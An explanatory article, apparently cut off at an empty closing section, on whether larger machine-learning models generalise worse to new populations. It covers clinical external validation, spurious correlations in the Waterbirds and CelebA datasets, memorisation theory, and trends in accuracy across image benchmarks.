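# Do Larger Models Generalise Worse to New Populations? Evidence and Ways to Tell Signal from Cohort Artefacts

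## What the question is, and the terms needed to follow it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the function fits a set of examples. A model's size is its number of parameters. Larger models have more capacity, meaning they can fit a wider range of patterns, and they usually score higher than smaller models trained on the same examples when tested on new cases from the same source. But many models, especially medical ones, are used on people whose data come from a different source, such as another hospital, country or make of scanner. The evidence is mixed on whether larger models still perform better there.

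In an invented example, a team has the records of 50,000 patients from one hospital and wants to use blood tests and vital signs to predict who will develop acute kidney injury in the next two days. It trains a small network with one million parameters and a large one with 100 million. It tests both on patients from the same hospital whose records it kept out of training (an in-distribution test), then on patients from a hospital abroad (an out-of-distribution test, called external validation in medicine). The team measures performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient who develops the injury gets a higher risk score than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

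### Three meanings of "generalises worse"

Suppose the small network scores 0.84 on the population it was trained on and 0.80 on a new population, and the large network scores 0.88 on the training population. Here are three possible results for the large network on the new population.

| | Home hospital | New hospital | Drop | New hospital, patients over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
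| Large model, rank reversal | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Large model, wider gap only | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Large model, loss in one subgroup | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

People describe all three as the larger model generalising worse, and they call for different decisions. Under rank reversal, a hospital that picks the model with the best home score picks the wrong one. With a loss in one subgroup, the large model is better on average and worse for the over-80s, so the choice depends on who the patients are. (Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup a model handles worst, is a common way to score this.)

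The "wider gap only" row causes the most confusion. The generalisation gap is a model's in-distribution score minus its out-of-distribution score, here 0.06 for the large model and 0.04 for the small one. The large model still ranks 82 pairs of patients in 100 correctly at the new hospital, compared with 80 for the small one. Its gap is wider because its lead over the small model was larger at the original hospital. A useless model that gave every patient the same risk would have a gap of zero, because it would score 0.5 at both hospitals. Training choices can have a milder version of this effect. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) warns that heavy weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, may shrink the gap by lowering the in-distribution score.

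The gap also doesn't measure how much accuracy a better model could recover. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for time series, describes a case with a home accuracy of 85% and a gap of 75 percentage points. No model could reach 85% on the new domain, because the best predictor that relies only on relations stable across domains gets 75%. The new population may also be harder to predict. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under such changes, describes records of New York police stops where accuracy differed widely by race and location. Training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce the differences, which suggests that those groups' records are noisier rather than that the models failed to transfer.

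The gap measures how far off a hospital would be if it used a model's home score to forecast performance on new patients. Choosing between two models requires comparing their scores on the same new patients.

### Signal, artefact and threshold

A signal is a relation between input and outcome that also holds in the new population. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, rises in any country when the kidneys fail. A cohort artefact is a relation that holds in the training cohort because of who was in it or how staff measured them, and fails elsewhere. For example, doctors at the home hospital might order a certain urine test only when they already suspect kidney trouble, so having had the test predicts kidney injury, whatever the result. If the hospital abroad orders it before every planned operation, mostly for fairly healthy people, having had the test predicts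 a lower risk there.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much such things can contribute to a good score. A deep-learning model that predicted hip fracture from radiographs had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random held-out set. When the investigators matched fracture and non-fracture cases on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner model, manufacturer and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Some of that loss is not an artefact, because age and falls are real causes of fracture in any hospital. The second drop is the worrying one, because the make of a scanner has no bearing on whether a bone is broken, and a held-out set from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem.

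AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To act on a score, a hospital also needs a decision threshold, the value above which it treats a case as positive, and calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If calibration is good, about one in five patients given a 20% risk should develop the injury. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the differences with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women from an external study, its AUROC was 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a cancer, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours. But there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Dividing every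 probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold.

So a model can miss most cases at a new hospital even though it still ranks patients well. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores or the threshold without retraining, can fix that kind of failure, but it can't fix a ranking that has gone wrong. A comparison of model sizes that reports only accuracy at the old threshold doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

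### How populations differ

Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue that clinical models fail to carry over between sites because patients vary, measurements vary, and both change over time. A slightly more detailed breakdown helps when comparing model sizes. X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome given the inputs.

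When only the mix of people differs, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, the new hospital has older patients, but a given set of results means the same thing. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a predictor fitted in one such population is equally valid in the other, provided the training data covered the kinds of patient found there. They add that an overly simple model may still go wrong. If risk climbs steeply after 75 and the model can only fit a straight line, the line that suits the home hospital's patients will not suit an older population. Extra capacity ought to help here, as long as the home data included enough old patients to show the steeper rise.

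AUROC also depends on how much patients differ, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that 104 cardiovascular models had a median AUROC of 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 at external validation. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from more uniform patients rather than faults in the models.

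With *a different base rate*, P(Y) changes, but patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it. If 8% of patients develop kidney injury at home and 4% abroad, a patient whom a well-calibrated home model puts at 20% has a true risk abroad of about 11%. The model is therefore miscalibrated abroad, but its AUROC doesn't change, because AUROC compares a patient with the outcome to a patient without it, however many there are of each. A change in base rate alone therefore can't produce a rank reversal in AUROC.

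*Different measurement* means that the patients' bodies are the same but are recorded differently. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner but used with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of body mass index, which staff measure in one place and patients report themselves in another. Even measurements cleaner than those in the training data can make a model's predictions worse.

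The *relation between input and outcome*, P(Y|X), can change. Butler and colleagues cite the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, so the same patient could count as a case under one definition but not the other. A model of any size that has learned the old relation well is wrong about the new one. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for changed labelling rules other than recalibrating the labels or relabelling some of the data.

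In healthcare, these changes occur together more often than not, according to Butler and colleagues, and different causes can produce the same statistical pattern. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Reweighting the data to match the new patients barely helps, because the failure comes from a difference in monitoring equipment.

### What "the same data" leaves free

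Two models trained on the same data share the same patients, recorded inputs and outcome labels. A fair comparison must also score both models on the same test patients. Many other things still tend to change with model size.

Architecture is the most obvious difference, other than size, that can affect a comparison between models. If the small model is a logistic regression and the large one is a transformer, the design of most current language models, any difference in results can't be attributed to size alone. Pretraining is a more serious problem. Large models are often trained first on a big general dataset, then fine-tuned on the task of interest. If the small model wasn't pretrained, the two models learned from different data. Training time also matters, because a large network stopped early can behave quite differently from one of the same size trained until it fits every training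 case.

Tuning, the choice of training settings, is harder to see from outside. These settings include the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physicists, shows that for a network of fixed size, the best values of both change as the amount of training grows. Using the same settings at every training budget therefore mixes the effects of scale with those of poor tuning. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) describe a developer who finds good settings on a small model and rescales them for a large one using the software's defaults, with no guarantee that the large model will beat the small one. Under a better recipe they review, doubling a network's width means halving the learning rate in its hidden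 layers. Comparing models of different sizes is therefore fairer when each gets equal tuning effort than when both use identical settings, provided neither is tuned on the new hospital's patients.

A difference between models can also be due to chance. Two runs of the same model that differ only in their random starting values can perform equally well on data like their training data but differently on data from elsewhere, a problem known as underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) compiles run-to-run standard deviations from medical-imaging studies, which range from 0.002 to 0.024. The large kidney model's lead of 0.02 at the new hospital would fall near the top of that range, so one run of each size would be weak evidence of a real difference. These figures come from datasets of a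 few hundred cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect the variation to shrink on larger ones.

### Two opposed expectations

Classical statistics predicts that as a model gains parameters, its error on new cases first falls, because it can describe the true pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. Results from deep learning have contradicted this. Lavie and colleagues give the example of fitting a polynomial to noisy points, in which the error peaks when there are as many coefficients as points, then falls again as coefficients are added. The fitting procedure favours small coefficients, so the simple terms capture the broad shape and the wiggly ones are used sparingly, to absorb the noise.

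Lavie and colleagues, however, use "generalisation" to mean accuracy on new data from the same distribution, so neither curve measures performance at a second hospital. Unlike noise, a cohort artefact recurs in the home hospital's held-out patients, so a model that uses it scores higher on the home test. The modern form of the pessimistic expectation is therefore that a larger network can pick up fainter quirks of the cohort, such as ordering habits or the traces a scanner leaves in an image, and raise its home score by using them.

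The optimistic view is that extra capacity lets a network learn richer features, drawing on many partial signs of the disease instead of one convenient proxy, and that these features transfer to new populations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) offers some support, citing earlier work in which scaling up data and model size together improved results on a wide range of robustness tests, roughly in line with in-distribution results. But because data and model size grew together, that work doesn't show the effect of size alone, and changing the random seed still substantially altered such models' out-of-distribution results.

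Both expectations can be right about the same network. The large kidney model may have learned both a slow pattern across five blood tests and the home doctors' habit of ordering a urine test when they are worried. The blood pattern still holds abroad, so if the urine test only became uninformative there, the large model would lose just part of its lead. To fall behind the small model, at 0.77 against 0.80, it would probably have to give the test so much weight that it ranked healthy surgical patients who get the test abroad above people whose kidneys are failing.

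## Bird and face photographs: larger networks and the rare group

Much of the evidence that extra capacity can hurt comes from two collections of photographs in which the label usually goes with an irrelevant feature (a spurious correlation). In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the irrelevant feature is the background. In CelebA, it must tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the irrelevant feature is gender. Researchers tested the models on the rare pictures in which the correlation fails, as a stand-in for a new population where such pictures are common.

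### The two datasets

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in a forest. The wrong background appears behind the remaining 5% of each type in the training set and behind half of each type in the test set. CelebA consists of real photographs, so its correlation between gender and hair colour comes from the collection itself. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists the group sizes.

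| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
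| | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's accuracies on the four groups. It is also the lowest accuracy the model could have in a new population with the same kinds of picture in different proportions, because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies. The average accuracy that these papers report weights the groups by their shares of the training data, so it is an in-distribution score.

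Accuracy on the rare group is noisy when the group is small. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% on that group has a standard error of almost four percentage points from the choice of test pictures alone.

In the 2019 experiments, ResNet-50, a pretrained 50-layer image network, reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yet it classified nearly every training picture correctly, including those in the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues then combined a penalty on large weights, thousands of times stronger than usual, with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains on whichever group has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and 86.7%. The penalty worked by preventing the network from fitting every training picture,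 so a smaller network might do better for the same reason.

### What happened as the models grew

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied model size directly. For CelebA they used a 10-layer network and changed its width, the number of channels in each layer, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed each picture through a frozen 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They multiplied the features by a random matrix, set negative values to zero and fitted a logistic regression to the outputs. They measured model size by the number of these outputs, which they varied from 1 to 10,000, because training adjusted only the logistic regression.

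Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all training cases. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised a reweighted loss:

average over training cases of (1/p_g) × loss

Here p_g is the share of the training set in the case's group. Each group then has the same total weight. On Waterbirds, misclassifying one waterbird pictured on land counts as much as misclassifying 62 landbirds pictured on land.

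| Reweighted training | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large enough to fit every training picture | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large enough to fit every training picture | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell on both datasets as the models grew. The larger model was therefore better on the training mix of pictures, but it was much worse on the rarest group. On CelebA, the large networks mislabelled more than 108 of the 180 blond men in the test set. The smaller model would therefore outperform the larger one in a new population made up mostly of the rarest group.

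The appendix repeats the experiment with ordinary training, without reweighting. Large models had the lowest average errors, 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds. Worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Increasing the size did no visible harm because the small models were already failing on the rare groups. Larger models did worse on these groups only with reweighting, which made the small models good at them.

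### Why memorising favours the shortcut

A large model could in principle learn whatever the small one learned and memorise the few training pictures that the small one got wrong. To explain why it doesn't, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simplified problem. The label y is +1 or −1, and so is the spurious attribute a. In majority cases a equals y, and in minority cases it is the opposite. Each case has three kinds of input:

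- a core feature, equal to y plus random noise (the bird);
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus random noise (the background);
- N noise features, which carry no information about either.

The noise features let the model memorise individual cases. When N is large, the noise patterns of any two cases are almost at right angles to each other. The model can therefore correct its score on one case by adding weight along that case's noise pattern, which leaves every other score almost unchanged. The correction doesn't help with new cases because their noise patterns are different.

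With enough noise features, many settings of the weights fit the training set perfectly, and the result depends on which one training reaches. Unpenalised logistic regression converges on the direction of the *maximum-margin* classifier, which is, up to scale, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares for which y times the score is at least 1 on every training case. Each memorised case adds roughly the same amount to the sum of squares, so training tends towards a solution that memorises few cases.

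A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise the minority cases, because that feature predicts the wrong label for them. If it relies on the core feature instead, it has to memorise every case, in any group, whose core feature is misleading because of noise. When the core feature is noisy and the minority is tiny, relying on the spurious feature leaves fewer cases to memorise.

#### A worked example

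Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of birds, 950 with the usual background and 50 with the wrong one. The background feature is always read correctly, but the bird's shape is misleading in 15% of pictures in every group. Each of these two features is either +1 or −1, and each picture also has a fingerprint of squared length 1.

With a weight of 1 on the background, the 950 usual pictures already meet the requirement. The other 50 score −1 but need +1, so each needs a correction of 2 along its fingerprint, which adds 2² = 4 to the sum of squares. The total is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201. With a weight of 1 on shape instead, 150 misleading pictures need correcting, and the total is 1 + 150 × 4 = 601.

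| Feature relied on | Pictures to memorise | Test error, usual background | Test error, wrong background | Average test error, 95:5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 50 | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Shape | 150 | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The solution with the smallest total, about 161, uses both shape and background, with weights of about 0.22 and 0.76. But the background outweighs the shape whenever the two conflict, so this model makes exactly the same test errors as the pure background model.

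A small model with no noise features can't memorise anything, so it makes some training errors. Under reweighting, the 50 unusual pictures count as much as the other 950. Relying on the background then gives a weighted error of 50%, compared with 15% for shape, so the small model ends up using shape. Under ordinary training, the background gives an error of 5% and shape still gives 15%, so the small model ends up using the background, like the large one.

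In a new population, the large model's error equals the share of birds with the wrong background, while the small reweighted model's error stays at 15%. The large model is therefore better only when that share is below 15%.

#### The majority fraction and the noise

Changing either of two numbers makes the large model rely on shape instead of background. If 200 of the 1,000 training pictures have the wrong background, relying on the background means memorising 200 pictures, compared with 150 for shape, so the model uses shape. It also uses shape if there are still only 50 odd pictures but the background is misleading to the model in 12% of cases. Relying on the background then means memorising 114 of the usual pictures and 44 of the odd ones, or 158 in all.

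Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They used 3,000 training cases, 90% of them in the majority, and gave the core feature's noise 100 times the variance of the spurious feature's. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, or when the majority and minority were the same size. Small models did better only when the core feature was at least as noisy as the spurious one.

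Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the result. When there are at least 2,000 majority cases for each minority case, the spurious feature is nearly noise-free and there are enough noise features, then the large model's worst-group error is at least two thirds. In a comparable setting without noise features, the reweighted model has a worst-group error below one quarter. The required imbalance is far greater than in Waterbirds, where the ratio is about 19 to 1, so the theorem shows that the mechanism can operate but doesn't predict the size of the effect on photographs. They also acknowledge that real networks may use a shortcut for other reasons, such as the true rule being more complex, even if it is accurate.

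Later experiments looked for memorisation inside trained networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) searched a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds for the channels that mattered most to each group. Switching off three or fewer of these changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in the rare groups and by at most about 2 in the common ones. Test accuracy on the rare groups stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if those channels stored individual training pictures. *FairDropout* (2025) also reports a large gap between training and test accuracy for the minority group, and finds that it takes fewer neurons to flip the prediction on a minority example. Both results support the memorisation part of the argument, but they don't test whether a larger network memorises more. The ResNet-50 also classified only 48%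 of its training landbirds on water correctly, far from the perfect fit assumed in the theory.

### Discarding data against reweighting it

Reweighting changes how much each training mistake adds to the loss, so it has no effect on a model that fits every training picture and makes no mistakes. This holds exactly in the simplified problem, where the maximum-margin classifier has to meet the same requirement on every case, whatever its weight 1/p_g. A large model therefore learns the same classifier with or without reweighting.

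Subsampling, which discards majority cases, does change the answer, because the model no longer has to fit the discarded pictures. In the worked example, subsampling would keep the 50 pictures with the wrong background and a random 50 of the 950 others. A model relying on the background would still have to memorise 50 pictures, but one relying on shape would have to memorise only about 15.

Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds pictures and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Larger models trained on these subsets had lower average and worst-group error than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the pictures with reweighting, had 25.6% and 11.3%. But a large network trained in the ordinary way on all the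 pictures had an average error of only 4.6%, so someone who expects the new population to look like the old one would prefer that network.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises a separate theoretical argument for discarding data, by Chaudhuri and colleagues (2023). They showed that, for maximum-margin classifiers, the extreme cases in a distribution strongly affect worst-group accuracy, and that subsampling can beat ordinary training even when the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not.

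Reweighting can still work if the large model is kept from fitting its training data perfectly. In the 2020 experiments, a strong penalty on the network's weights substantially lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models. With that penalty, larger models did better on Waterbirds across the sizes tested, but a small model was still best on CelebA. Another option is to stop training early, and *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) finds that reweighting has its effect on such models early in training. For models too small to fit everything, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that well-chosen example weights beat discarding data, especially when data are limited. That study retrains only a network's last layer, so whether a model is too small depends on how the number of features entering that layer compares with the number of retraining cases.

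What to discard also matters. Balancing the four groups requires knowing which pictures have the wrong background, and in practice people often know only the labels. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced the classes instead. On CelebA this means discarding pictures of people who aren't blond, so all the blond men stay and worst-group accuracy rises. On Waterbirds it means discarding about 70% of the landbirds, which would cut the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. Showing the smaller class more often, instead of discarding pictures, did badly on CelebA in long training runs. They think this was probably because the network overfitted to the few blond men in the repeated pictures.

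### Pham and colleagues' reply

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied the case where nobody has recorded the groups, so reweighting by group is impossible. They trained models in the ordinary way until the models fitted nearly all the training data. They varied the depth and width of several families of image network, some pretrained on ImageNet and some started from random weights. They also tested language models on a sentence-comparison task.

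In almost all of these settings, larger models did no worse on the worst group. Size made little difference for networks trained from scratch. It also made little difference for pretrained networks on CelebA, but on Waterbirds their worst-group error fell steadily as the networks got larger. The 152-layer ResNet had about 18% less worst-group error than the 18-layer one, though Pham and colleagues don't say whether they mean percentage points or a proportion. They advised practitioners without group labels to use larger pretrained models.

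The two sets of results are compatible, and much of the difference comes from the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues' main result concerns reweighted training, and they had already reported in an appendix that size did no harm under ordinary training. In the worked example, both the small and the large model rely on the background under ordinary training, so the large one can't do worse than the small one.

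That explains why size did no harm. Size probably helped pretrained networks on Waterbirds because it meant something different for them than in the 2020 version of the experiment. In that version, every model received the same frozen features from the same ResNet-18, and a larger model only had more random combinations of them. It could memorise more, but it had no better information about the bird. A pretrained ResNet-152 has different features from a ResNet-18, though both learned them from the same ImageNet pictures. If those features make the bird easier to recognise, the core feature becomes less noisy. Suppose that in the worked example shape is misleading in 3% of pictures instead of 15%. Relying on shape then means memorising 30 pictures, fewer than the 50 for the background, so even a model with unlimited room to memorise will use shape.

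This reading also fits the networks trained from scratch, which, whatever their size, had to learn what birds look like from 4,795 pictures. But Pham and colleagues didn't measure how noisy the features were, so this reading remains an inference. They also used the same training settings for every size within a series, so tuning may account for some of the differences.

The large models still did not do well on the rare group, even though their size didn't hurt. Pham and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds for their own ordinary training, compared with 84.6% for group DRO in 2019. They recommend group DRO where group labels exist.

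### Later work on size and pretraining

LaBonte and colleagues reran the Pham experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing considerably improved the trend with model size. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend. With ConvNeXt-V2, a newer family of pretrained image networks, larger models did better on both datasets as long as the balancing method suited the data, and they kept improving well beyond the size needed to fit every training picture. With unbalanced classes or the wrong balancing method, increasing model size had no effect or made results worse. The worst cases were on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

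So a larger model can fit the training data perfectly without doing worse on the rare group. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that in the pretrained features of bird and face pictures, the spurious signal may not be much clearer than the core one. Large models also did better under that condition in the 2020 simulations. LaBonte and colleagues do not give a full explanation.

More recent comparisons under ordinary training are mixed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) compares pretrained ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 networks over three runs each. With the larger network, worst-group accuracy went from 68.7% to 72.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.9% to 47.4% on CelebA and from 28.8% to 24.6% on a set of chest radiographs. Average accuracy rose slightly on all three. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 3.7 percentage points, so none of these changes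 is firm evidence that size helps or hurts. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) finds that, across seven datasets, larger models were slightly better overall but not reliably better for the worst-served group.

The gains are much bigger when the range of sizes is wider and the pretraining is more modern. *$A^2$* (2026) uses two networks from DINOv2, a family pretrained on images without labels. On centre crops of the Waterbirds pictures, worst-group accuracy was 78.7% for the 21-million-parameter network and 94.9% for the 1.1-billion-parameter network. But the birds tend to sit in the middle of the picture, so a centre crop removes much of the misleading background. With random crops, the small network's worst-group accuracy was 32.4%. The choice of crop changed its accuracy by 46 percentage points, nearly three times the 16-point gain from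 a fiftyfold increase in size.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tests six pretrained networks on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose from 54.7% to 85.4% as scale and pretraining improved together, but all six networks still used the shortcuts. A method designed to remove them raised the best network's accuracy by 13.9 percentage points, to 99.3%, so its errors under ordinary training came from how it used its features rather than from pictures that were too hard. Size helps less once a method has dealt with the shortcut. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which applies a different debiasing method to another Waterbirds variant, the largest of three networks had a worst-group accuracy about 3 percentage points higher than the smallest, which was already above 90%.

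The recent evidence least favourable to larger models comes from models that get no training on the task. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, all trained on pictures and captions from the web. Such a model classifies a picture by picking the best match from several descriptions, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". The memorisation argument doesn't apply directly, because the task has no skewed training set, but the models can pick up similar associations from the web.

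Sarridis and colleagues also used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, can suggest the wrong type of car. Across all the models, parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

Those correlations mix the effect of size with that of everything else that differs between models, so the paper also compares models that differ only in the size of the image network. On average across 26 comparisons, the larger model gained 2.6 percentage points on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with 12 increases and 13 decreases. In one family, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as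 the model grew. The 26 comparisons also come from only 11 sets of models, and many share a model, so they carry less information than 26 independent ones would. They are good evidence that size doesn't reliably help with two shortcuts at once, but weak evidence that it hurts.

The amount of pretraining data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently, with a correlation of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Careful selection of the data seemed to matter too. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute that difference to the filtering alone, but the averages don't establish this, because the two collections were used to train different kinds of network.

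## Image benchmarks: an average trend and the subsets it hides

The researchers who used Waterbirds and CelebA knew in advance which feature would mislead their models, but for most image collections nobody knows this. Another approach is to train many models on pictures from one source, test them all on pictures from another, and see whether the models that do best on the first source also do best on the second.

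### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy on a home source with accuracy on a new source for more than 3,000 models. For each pair of sources, they trained models on the home source, varying the design, training settings and amount of data. They then plotted each model as a point, with home accuracy on the horizontal axis and new-source accuracy on the vertical axis.

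For most pairs, the points lay close to a straight line. R² measures this fit as the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested on a set that other researchers collected in almost the same way. It was 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, at 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

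The line is straight only because Miller and colleagues stretched both axes with the probit function. This function converts an accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7. A small model with 84.1% accuracy on the original source then has a probit score of 0.7 on the new source, which is an accuracy of 75.8%. A large model with 97.7% on the original source has a score of 1.4 on the new one, or 91.9%. The large model is more accurate on both sources and loses less accuracy between them.

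To explain the line, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case with two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. A linear classifier looks at the clouds along a single direction, and its accuracy depends on how far apart their centres are in that direction relative to their spread. Moving to the new source multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, which gives

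probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(home accuracy)

for every classifier. The centres also shift in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one a classifier uses, so this shift has little effect. The error it causes shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

This argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned, which is not the case when a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses. In the kidney example, the data shift along the direction used by models that rely on the urine test, and the models that rely on it most lose the most performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a related finding. Methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled pictures failed on datasets where an attribute had a strong spurious correlation with the label, but not on groups defined only by the kind of object shown.

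Miller and colleagues also varied the size and other settings of models trained on CIFAR-10. The models moved along the existing line, again with an R² of 0.99. Where such a line holds, a larger model that scores higher on the original data should also score higher on the new source. But the line doesn't always hold. When the researchers added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, R² fell to 0.44. On tumour slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the original data scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

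### A comparison of 100 pretrained models

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) looked at size more directly in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained image networks, with 3 million to 600 million parameters, on five datasets, each with several sources or styles. They kept one source out of training, such as the artworks in a dataset that also had photographs, cartoons and sketches, and tested the networks on it.

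In almost every family of networks, error on the unseen source fell as models grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. Networks pretrained on more images also did better. On OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of everyday object, a 50-layer ResNet trained with the best of many specialised algorithms reached 64.7% accuracy on the unseen source, while a large vision transformer with ordinary fine-tuning reached 87.4%. The gain can't all be due to size, because the transformer also had a different design and more pretraining data.

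Larger models were also better calibrated, showing less overconfidence on the unseen source. Naganuma and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by the model's stated confidence and averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. Earlier studies on data from the training source had found modern deep networks worse calibrated than small older ones. In the new results, three models trained on pictures and captions and used without fine-tuning were an exception, as their calibration got worse as the image network grew.

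Some model families didn't fit the accuracy trend. The old VGG networks did poorly for their size. EfficientNets, whose designers used an automated search for high ImageNet accuracy, did worse on unseen sources than expected from that accuracy.

For each network, Naganuma and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out images from the training sources. This is fair because a developer often has no labelled data from the new source, but it means their results cover only models tuned for accuracy on the training sources.

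### How the choice of models can hide an inverse trend

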